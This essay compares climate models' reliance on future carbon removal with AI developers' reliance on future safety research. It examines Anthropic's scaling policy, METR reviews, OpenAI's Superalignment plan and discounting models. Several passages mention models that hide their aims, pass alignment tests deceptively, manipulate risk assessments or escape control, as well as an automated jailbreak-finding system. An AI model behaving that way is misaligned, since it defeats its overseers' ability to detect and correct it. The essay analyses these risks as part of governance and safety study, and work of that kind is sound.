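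The assumption was public. Obersteiner and colleagues had proposed BECCS in one of the most widely read scientific journals. Fuss and colleagues published their count of 101 out of 116 pathways in October 2014, fourteen months before governments adopted the Paris Agreement, under a title that called the practice a bet. They also wrote that policymakers would need a much more complete picture of negative emissions than they had, which suggests that the researchers closest to the subject did not think policymakers had understood the assumption. Skea and colleagues later conceded something similar about targets set for 2100.

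Readers can also miss most of the removal in a pathway because graphs usually show net emissions, and the part of the curve below zero is easy to mistake for the whole amount removed. In the 1.6 °C ceiling run from GET-Climate, that part is 170 billion tonnes. Total removals are 980 billion tonnes, but most of this offsets emissions in the same years and is not visible in the curve. A minister would have needed a separate graph of gross emissions and gross removals to see it.

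## Future safety research in AI roadmaps

Climate models could allow more emissions now because they assumed that CO2 would be removed later. AI developers could similarly build more capable systems now and count on later research to make them safe. Some already expect AI systems to do much of that research. Whether their published plans rely on it depends on the details of those plans. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published many such details, including grades for its own progress.

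### Anthropic's thresholds and promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. The policy covers four capabilities that would make AI much more dangerous. For each, Anthropic sets out its own plan and, separately, what it thinks every leading developer should do.

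| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve existing protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on the likeliest threats | The same argument, covering well-funded groups too |
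| AI with wide access to sensitive systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that AI will not carry out such sabotage |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research | Security research, records of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, tests of safeguards, published reports | Strong arguments that thieves backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the AI itself will not cause a catastrophe |

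*Simplified from Anthropic's policy.*

Anthropic expects to carry out its own plan whatever other companies do, but says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For known weapons and for sabotage, it expects to meet the recommendations anyway. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk and can't guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be. Its plan for automated research therefore lists actions without setting a level of safety they must achieve.

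Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a stricter rule. Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026.

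The current version contains two narrower promises to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if several companies are close in capability and some are careless, when Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

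Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the total risk depends on all developers. If one pauses development to build safeguards while others continue without them, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. The argument resembles Lackner and colleagues' point about free riding in climate policy.

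There are other arguments for non-binding goals. Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded, because the company could revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments. A promise to stop also gives a company a motive to decide that its models have not reached the threshold. Anthropic hopes that public goals will act as a "forcing function", a deadline that gets many departments to work together.

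The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The change also matters outside the company, since GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. The argument about competitors explains why a company might not want to stop alone, but it does not show that the risk of carrying on is acceptable.

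### Measuring progress against an unobservable rate

The automated research threshold is the most important of the four, because faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI capabilities improve at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

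Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as 9 times as much computing power. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so progress at double the rate means about 81× in a single year. As a formula:

acceleration = ln(observed yearly scale-up) / ln(baseline yearly scale-up)

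With 81× observed and a baseline of 9×, the acceleration is exactly 2. This result depends heavily on the baseline. If normal progress would have been 12× a year, the same 81× is an acceleration of only 1.77, which is below the threshold, while a baseline of 7× gives 2.26.

Anthropic requires progress to be twice as fast as two baselines. One is the fastest progress it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic can measure this from its records, though imperfectly. The other is the rate it would expect now without significant help from AI. Nobody can observe this rate, because Anthropic's researchers already use AI and no comparable company works without it. Carbon budgets avoid this difficulty because they count the CO2 that people have emitted. Anthropic's task is more like estimating how many tonnes of CO2 a climate policy has prevented,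 which depends on a guess about what would have happened without the policy.

The threshold has also "proven difficult to operationalize", as Anthropic admits in the policy. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like". In April it clarified that it meant twice the progress, not twice the productivity of its researchers. In July it added that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stays steady.

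Anthropic reported in August that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw the unredacted report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In Anthropic's example, that is about 76× a year instead of 81×, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty about the baseline. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

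METR also estimated that capabilities are now improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). On a baseline of 9× a year, that range runs from 17× to 729× a year. Readers cannot check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could speed up other developers.

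On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. Allowing this is sensible, since Anthropic had already acknowledged that it once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them, so outsiders cannot examine the forecast it used to decide that it had met its most important threshold.

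Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of AI research that AI itself performs, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would help outsiders follow how research is being automated, but they would not show how fast progress would be without AI.

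### Goals, deadlines and grades

The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap are more concrete. The company publishes a target date for each goal and reports what happened. Its *Previous goals* archive, which covers goals it has completed, changed or withdrawn, also records how confident the company was about some of them.

| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Result by 19 October 2026 |
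|---|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Done, as recorded on 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | High | Done on 29 March |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None given | Done, as recorded on 8 July |
| Study how research would work under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | None given | "Broadly achieved" |
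| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | None given | Done |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Withdrawn |
| Find ways around safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Done on 6 October 2026 |

*Compiled from Anthropic's archive and roadmap.*

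This is a good record compared with carbon removal, where companies have left most of their planned capacity unbuilt. But it is limited as evidence, because Anthropic set and graded the goals itself, and several required only a report or a prototype. Anthropic also gave its confidence levels in words instead of percentages, and there are too few goals to tell whether "moderate" ones succeed less often than "high" ones.

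The goal on safeguards had the clearest test. Anthropic built an automated system to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and compared it with people who had competed for rewards. Anthropic reports that the system did better in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The comparisons involved eight questions and three generations of safeguards against biological weapons. The system took one or two days, while the competitions had taken weeks or months.

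The alignment goal went less well. Alignment here means ensuring that models don't cause harm of their own accord and that they follow Claude's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Anthropic checked a sample of its training data against the constitution but found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and it no longer does this routinely. It also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It has since withdrawn the goal while it considers which alignment goals would be most effective. For now, its only remaining commitment in this area is to keep the published constitution up to date.

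The roadmap therefore has no dated alignment goal, even though alignment is where Anthropic most needs new methods. But it lists systematic alignment audits among the things Anthropic expects to have in place by the time AI can automate research, which Anthropic considers plausible as soon as early 2027. The main security goal is not due until July 2027, and two more goals, on automated investigation of attacks and central records of AI development, are due on 1 January. All three were still open in October, three weeks before Anthropic declared the research threshold met.

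In May, Anthropic also said it had become sceptical that isolated computer networks were feasible within one to two years. These networks would make its models much harder to steal, but they might come too late, because Anthropic thought powerful AI might arrive in that time. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon. Anthropic's doubt resembles the one about BECCS, though Anthropic raised it openly and within months of setting the goal.

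### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* instead measures acceleration against progress in 2024. It defines the most dangerous level of AI self-improvement partly as AI producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Progress in 2024 has already happened, whereas Anthropic's baseline, the rate expected without AI, has to be estimated. But a comparison with 2024 cannot separate the effect of AI from that of extra staff or computing power.

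Under that version, OpenAI also had to halt development of a model at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards, rather than carry on in the hope of a later remedy. But OpenAI shared Anthropic's worry about competition, and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has since changed its rules. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

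Google DeepMind came closer to relying on a method that did not yet exist. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a first defence against models that might deceive people. For models that could scheme in ways this monitoring would miss, it said only that it was researching what to do. Google DeepMind did not claim that this future work made present development safe, but its plan named no method to use once existing ones stopped working.

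### Using AI to do the safety research

Automated alignment research, which uses AI systems to research how to make later AI systems safe, is the closest match to negative emissions. Developers are counting on a future capability to deal with a danger they are creating now.

OpenAI made this an explicit plan in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). It aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI, and to do so within four years. A new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The team would develop training methods that still work when people cannot judge the model's output, check whether the resulting model was aligned, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models. OpenAI promised the effort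 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after it was formed, when Sutskever and Leike left. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised computing power. OpenAI kept the goal of building an automated researcher, but the emphasis has changed. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that it had already met its goal of an automated research "intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could work on safety, but it could equally work on making AI more capable, so the 2028 target is not a date for solving alignment.

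There is now some evidence about how well AI does this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is much stronger evidence than modellers had for BECCS when they adopted it, because the agents did the actual work and beat people at it. But each failure came with a measurement, so the agents could try an idea, see whether the score improved and try again. The same is true of Anthropic's jailbreak system.

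Many of the hardest problems have no such score. A model that hides its aims would do well on tests of those aims. Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to escape human control. When models do well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether they have just learned to pass them.

Without a score, a researcher has to judge which ideas are promising, and AI is much worse at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below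 chance on TASTE* repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it. The test is small and experts disagree, so it cannot show that models are getting worse, but it gives no sign that their judgement is improving along with their other abilities.

### What the current safety case rests on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how far the company currently relies on future methods. It argues that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, first because they are probably not good enough at acting in secret. The argument also draws on claims about the models' training, the results of alignment tests, and the chance that monitoring would catch harmful behaviour. The report includes a review of this assessment by Claude.

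METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

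The present case for safety depends largely on limits on what models can do, which will disappear as models improve, rather than on research that has yet to succeed. Under Anthropic's policy, the argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations" at first but will need other support as the risk becomes harder to rule out. That support has to come from better monitoring and better evidence about what models are inclined to do. Unless developers slow down, both have to be ready before the capability limits are gone.

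The margin may already be shrinking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse went unnoticed for eleven months. Existing safeguards can fail too, and a plan that only counts the measures on its list would not account for this.

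### How far the comparison with negative emissions holds

The solver in a climate model trades future carbon removal directly for present emissions. None of the AI plans contains such a calculation. Anthropic justifies continuing by arguing that present risk is low and that stopping unilaterally might make things worse. OpenAI's 2025 rule required a halt. The 2023 Superalignment plan is the closest match, because OpenAI intended to keep advancing towards superintelligence while looking for a way to align it. The prospect of future safety research makes it easier to continue, but even in the Superalignment plan it did not determine how much risk the company could take, as removal in a model determines how much can be emitted.

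The AI plans are less specific than the climate pathways about size and cost. Climate modellers stated how much carbon dioxide BECCS would remove and at what cost, so critics could check those figures against available land and actual results. Nobody has estimated how much alignment research is enough. OpenAI's 20% was a share of computing power, which is an input, and the roadmap's goals are separate projects. Critics can therefore show that an AI plan's deadline has passed, but not how far the plan falls short on safety.

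If carbon removal fails, scientists can at least estimate the extra warming. A failure of alignment research would be harder to recognise because the evidence might still look reassuring. A BECCS plant can't falsify its own records to avoid correction, but Anthropic warns in its policy that advanced AI might produce much of the research behind a risk assessment and be capable of manipulating it.

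An AI developer that finds its alignment methods inadequate in 2027 can delay its next model, whereas nobody in 2070 can undo the emissions of 2030. Developers have sometimes slowed down without being required to. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some training in 2026 to improve safety, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced a delay to Anthropic's next model. The weakness of this fallback is that the companies decide whether to use it, at a time when they have the most to lose by stopping.

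Whether the harm can be reversed depends on when someone notices the problem. A company can withdraw or retrain a faulty model, but it cannot take back a stolen copy or knowledge of how to make a weapon, and it might be unable to regain control of a system that had escaped. Warming is also hard to reverse, but it grows with each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, so a partial failure of carbon dioxide removal causes partial harm. A small gap in AI safeguards could cause little damage or a great deal, and nobody knows how to estimate which.

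The best objection to the whole comparison is that the amount of research AI can do grows with the capability that creates the risk. A more capable AI system may also be a better safety researcher, and a developer can run thousands of copies of it, whereas emitting more CO2 does not improve the technology for removing it. On this view, it is reasonable to expect much more safety research in future than people could do now.

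But the same labour speeds up progress in AI capabilities. Suppose safety researchers need four years to solve a problem, and AI will become dangerous in four years if they haven't solved it. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of work, each takes two years and the safety work still finishes only just in time. Now suppose one of the four years of safety work consists of checks that only people can do. The safety work then takes two and a half years, which is half a year too long. If AI makes everything else four times as fast, the danger arrives after one year, but the safety work takes a year and nine months.

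Developers can change this result by giving safety research a larger share of AI labour, checking that research faster, or slowing the work on capabilities. They can also find out early whether AI can do safety research, which was never possible with carbon removal planned for the 2070s. An experiment takes weeks or months, and developers can run it on today's models before relying on the results. The tests so far suggest that AI can already do much of the safety work where success is easy to measure, but that people still need to choose what to work on.

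## Discount rates in climate pathways and in AI models

Removing CO2 late in the century looks cheap in climate pathways partly because of the discount rate, one of the most disputed numbers in climate economics. A few models of AI's effect on the world also include a discount rate. Most AI roadmaps don't, although anyone deciding whether to delay a dangerous technology also weighs the present against the future.

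### From present value to the Ramsey formula

An investment of $26 today at 5% a year will grow to about $1,000 in 75 years. At a discount rate of 5%, a $1,000 cost due in 75 years therefore counts as about $26 today. At 2% it counts as about $226. Suppose a planner can either cut a tonne of CO2 today for $100 or remove it from the air in 75 years for $1,000. The removal looks much cheaper at 5%, but the cut looks much cheaper at 2%.

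Economists usually derive the rate from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + η · g

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, which is how much less a person's welfare counts each year simply because it comes later. The second term, ηg, reflects the expectation that people will be richer. Consumption per person is expected to grow at rate g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. After *t* years of growth, an extra dollar is worth e^(−ηgt) times what it is worth today. Multiplying this by the time-preference factor, e^(−δt), gives e^(−(δ+ηg)t), so the discount rate is δ + ηg.

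The best-known dispute over discount rates was between the economist Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government in 2006, and William Nordhaus, who created DICE.

| | δ | η | g | r | $1,000 in 75 years counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $352 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $18 |

Stern saw no ethical reason to value people less because they are born later, so his 0.1% rate of pure time preference reflects only the chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy the benefits. Nordhaus chose values that made the discount-rate formula match the returns people earn on investments. Limiting warming to 2 °C or less is typically optimal in Nordhaus's DICE model only at very low discount rates such as Stern's.

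### Why the rate matters even with a fixed target

The dispute over discount rates also applies to target-driven models, which take the carbon budget as given. The budget limits only total emissions, and the discount rate partly determines when the cuts happen.

The economist Harold Hotelling worked out the logic in 1931 for the owner of a mine, and a carbon budget is also a limited stock to use up over time. Suppose cutting one more tonne costs $50 this year and would cost $51 next year. At a 5% discount rate, next year's cost counts as only $48.57, so the solver postpones the cut. It keeps postponing until the next cut would cost $52.50 next year, when waiting no longer saves anything. On the cheapest pathway, the carbon price therefore rises at the discount rate:

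p(t) = p(0) · e^(rt)

A high rate gives a price that starts low and ends very high.

Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, measured the effect with the WITCH model. Their 168 runs combined seven carbon budgets, eight discount rates from 1% to 8%, and three assumptions about removal technology. The solver found a solution for all but four. The table shows two of the runs, both with BECCS and direct air capture available.

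| Budget of 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 for 2011–2100 | 5% discount rate | 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020, per tonne | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $1,093 | $289 |
| Overshoot, as a share of the budget | 46% | 16% |
| Year of net zero CO2 | 2072 | 2079 |

*Results from Emmerling and colleagues.*

The prices follow Hotelling's rule closely, rising by about 5.1% and 2.1% a year. The lower discount rate avoids around 300 billion tonnes of overshoot, defined here as total net-negative emissions.

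In the last row, the run with the stricter early policy reaches net zero seven years later. A simple example based on the equations of Emmerling and colleagues shows why. In this example, the world would emit 40 billion tonnes a year without climate policy and has a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes for the next 80 years. The cost of cutting one more tonne rises with the square of the share of emissions already cut.

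| Net CO2 emissions, billion tonnes a year | 5% discount rate | 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 31 | 22 |
| After 40 years | 17 | 13 |
| After 80 years | −24 | 0 |
| Net zero reached after | 61 years | 80 years |

Both pathways emit 1,000 billion tonnes in total. With a 5% discount rate, emissions stay high for decades, so they later have to fall steeply and go far below zero to compensate. With a 2% rate, emissions fall early and can then approach zero slowly. The sudden cuts at the start are unrealistic because the example leaves out the existing power plants and factories that would have to be replaced. An early net zero date can therefore be a sign that cuts were delayed, which governments could easily miss if they compare climate plans by their net zero years.

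The discount rate has a larger effect on overshoot when the modeller allows more carbon removal, which is also a contested assumption. Each extra percentage point on the discount rate added 11.7 points to the overshoot when both removal technologies were available, 5.7 with BECCS alone and 1.6 with neither.

The study's other results are less general. Across all the runs, raising the discount rate by one percentage point lowered the first carbon price by only about 6%, and the statistical evidence for this effect was weak. WITCH is also just one model. Across five models in the SSP archive, pathways with budgets close to 1,000 billion tonnes had an average overshoot of only 14%, so the 46% figure is not typical for a budget of that size. For budgets of around 400 billion tonnes, however, the average overshoot was 91%.

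The discount rate also affects how the cost of climate policy is split between generations. At 5%, the policy costs people in 2080–2110 about four times the share of their income that it costs people in 2020–2050. At 2–3%, the shares are roughly equal.

### Market rates and ethical rates

Detailed process-based models typically use 5–6%, in line with market interest rates. WITCH's own default settings give an average of 3.4%.

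One argument for using market discount rates is that money spent on climate measures could be invested elsewhere. If another investment earns 5% a year, spending the money on a climate measure that returns 2% leaves future people poorer than they could have been. A modeller who wants to predict what companies will build under a given carbon price also needs the rate those companies face, whether or not it is ethically justified.

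The usual reply is that nobody is setting the money aside. The $26 that could grow to $1,000 by the time carbon removal has to be paid for will probably be spent on something else, and the people who will have to pay have no say in that. Emmerling and colleagues add that economists generally recommend risk-free, long-term public rates for problems like climate change. They cite a 2018 survey by the economist Moritz Drupp and colleagues, in which more than three quarters of some 200 experts found a rate of 2% acceptable. In 2010, the United States government used 3% as its central discount rate for the social cost of carbon.

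Emmerling and colleagues also argue that combining a strict temperature limit with a high discount rate is inconsistent, because strict limits are optimal in cost-benefit models only at low rates. I think that claim is too strong.

A government can adopt a strict limit as a precaution against disaster, without any cost-benefit calculation, and still want to meet it as cheaply as possible.

The equity argument is stronger. Most IAMs use one discount rate both to predict how companies will respond to a carbon price, which is a factual question, and to decide how to share the costs between generations, which is an ethical one. A pathway calculated at 5% therefore contains a moral judgement that looks like a technical input. Policymakers had little chance to notice this, because the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C barely mentioned the choice of rate.

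### Discounting in GATE

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has built what it calls an integrated assessment model of AI automation. As its paper *GATE* (2025) explains, spending on chips and research increases computing power, which allows AI to take over more tasks. Automation then raises world output, and some of that output goes back into AI. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research so as to maximise

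∫ e^(−(β − n)t) · (c(t)^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, n is population growth and β is the discount rate. By default, β is 5% and η is 1.45. The structure is much like that of DICE, except that the planner gives up consumption now for later automation rather than for a cooler climate.

GATE discounts future consumption at more than the stated 5%. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI calls β a "consumption discount rate" and supports it with the rates of 3–7% that developed countries use. Those rates correspond to r in the Ramsey formula. But the equation applies β to welfare, which makes it δ, and the growth term is added to it. With ordinary growth of 2% a year, GATE's consumption discount rate is 5% + 1.45 × 2% = 7.9%. For that rate to be 5%, β would have to be 2.1%. The planner in GATE therefore discounts the future more heavily than the cited evidence supports.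 A lower β would probably make the planner invest even more in AI at the start, because the benefits of automation come later.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, under the model's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Both writers worked on the model, but they consider this extremely unlikely. The planner's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers cannot move to new tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks. Epoch AI describes such results as conditional forecasts, useful mainly for their general patterns, and climate modellers defend their pathways in much the same way.

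Epoch AI has not shown how much the discount rate contributes to these results. Its list of the most influential parameters includes the computing power needed for automation and the returns to research, but not the discount rate. In its documentation, Epoch AI only promises a full sensitivity analysis, though users can change the rate in the public interactive version. The rate may well matter less than in climate models, because the benefits arrive sooner. Lowering it from 5% to 2% makes a benefit 75 years away count almost nine times as much, but a benefit ten years away count only about a third more (82% of its full value instead of 61%).

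According to Potlogea and Ho, sceptics object that GATE leaves out the slow spread of new technology, the robots needed for manual work and the market power of AI companies. Some AI researchers, by contrast, find it too cautious, because in the model AI cannot rapidly improve its own software unless the wider economy also grows. The GATE paper lists further simplifications, including a fixed relationship between human and AI labour that would probably change as AI improves.

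For decisions about safety, GATE's biggest omission is the risk of catastrophe. The blog post *On not feeling the AGI* points out that the model ignores the chance that people lose control of AI or that everyone dies. Just as DICE without climate damage would give no reason to cut emissions, GATE gives no reason to slow AI down for safety. Its finding that the world invests too little in AI holds only if the harms are small, and Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the harms need weighing too.

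### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones included the danger in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). A planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing human extinction. In its simplest form, the planner chooses the number of years T that maximises

e^(−mT) · u(c · e^(gT))

The first factor is the probability of surviving T years at a yearly risk of m, and the second is the welfare people get from their increased consumption. The planner should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth another year's risk, which happens once a year of life is worth g/m times a year's consumption.

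Suppose the AI raises growth to 10% a year, the yearly risk is 1%, and a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. The planner then stops when it is worth ten times as much. How long that takes depends on η:

| η | Years of running the AI | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |

With η at 2, extra consumption quickly loses its value, so people who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives for more. In climate policy, however, a higher η raises the discount rate and so favours later action. Nordhaus's η of 2 therefore supports slower emissions cuts but much more caution about AI, while Stern's η of 1 supports faster cuts and much less caution about AI. Pure time preference plays no part in this simple version.

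The conclusion changes again if AI also saves lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that the planner in Jones's model then accepts a much higher total risk. Lives are at stake on both sides, so the diminishing value of extra consumption matters less.

In a 2016 paper, Jones treated safety as a luxury good, meaning that people are willing to give up more consumption for it as they get richer. This could justify holding back growth, or steering research towards saving lives. But the economist Phil Trammell argues in *Economics of AI*, an Epoch AI podcast interview, that new goods can reverse this relationship. If AI keeps producing things that people badly want, extra consumption might stay valuable, and a single fixed η would be misleading.

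### When to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies. Launching at once then increases life expectancy as long as the risk of everyone dying is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40 years.

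That result depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as one now. With a yearly death rate of m and a discount rate of ρ, the value of a person's remaining life is 1/(m + ρ) years. At a discount rate of 3%, the 40 years shrink to about 18 and the 1,400 years to about 33, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch would be twice as good, it rises to 72%.

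Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The table gives the best delay when the risk starts at 50%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3%, and life afterwards twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | 29 years | Launch at once |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
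| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

*From Bostrom's tables of optimal delays.*

In the top row, two changes to the assumptions turn "launch at once" into "never launch" and back again. In the bottom row, the same changes hardly matter, because safety improves so quickly that nearly everyone should wait a few years. The speed at which safety research reduces the risk therefore matters at least as much as the discount rate, and nobody knows how to measure that speed.

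A higher discount rate can also favour either delay or earlier action. In climate pathways, it favours putting off emissions cuts. In Bostrom's model, it favours a later AI launch if the benefit is mainly a longer life, since most of the extra years are far away. If life would also become much better straight away, a higher rate can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want that improvement sooner.

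In more detailed versions of the model, the best strategy is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers can study the finished system.

The largest ethical choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is to count only people who are already alive, which gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. This choice is separate from the discount rate. Bostrom says that he has set future generations' interests aside, but critics doubt that readers will keep this in mind. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter expected people to quote it as general support for going faster. The reply was that concern for existing people may be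 one part of a more complex ethical view, and is worth studying separately. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means that the delays in the table are not policy recommendations.

Counting future people does not necessarily rule out taking risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

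### What decisions about delay imply

Most AI roadmaps don't state a discount rate. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out thresholds and safeguards but no formula for weighing earlier benefits against later harm. Readers might try to infer a rate from what the companies do.

Suppose that the world would lose a tenth of a year's welfare if a new generation of AI were delayed by a year. Extinction would end all future welfare. If welfare otherwise stays constant, that future welfare is worth 1/δ years of present welfare, where δ is the annual discount rate. The delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the probability of extinction by at least 0.1 × δ.

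| δ | Cost of extinction, in years of present welfare | Smallest risk reduction that justifies the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Stern) | 1,000 | 0.01 percentage points |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 67 | 0.15 percentage points |
| 5% (GATE's default) | 20 | 0.5 percentage points |

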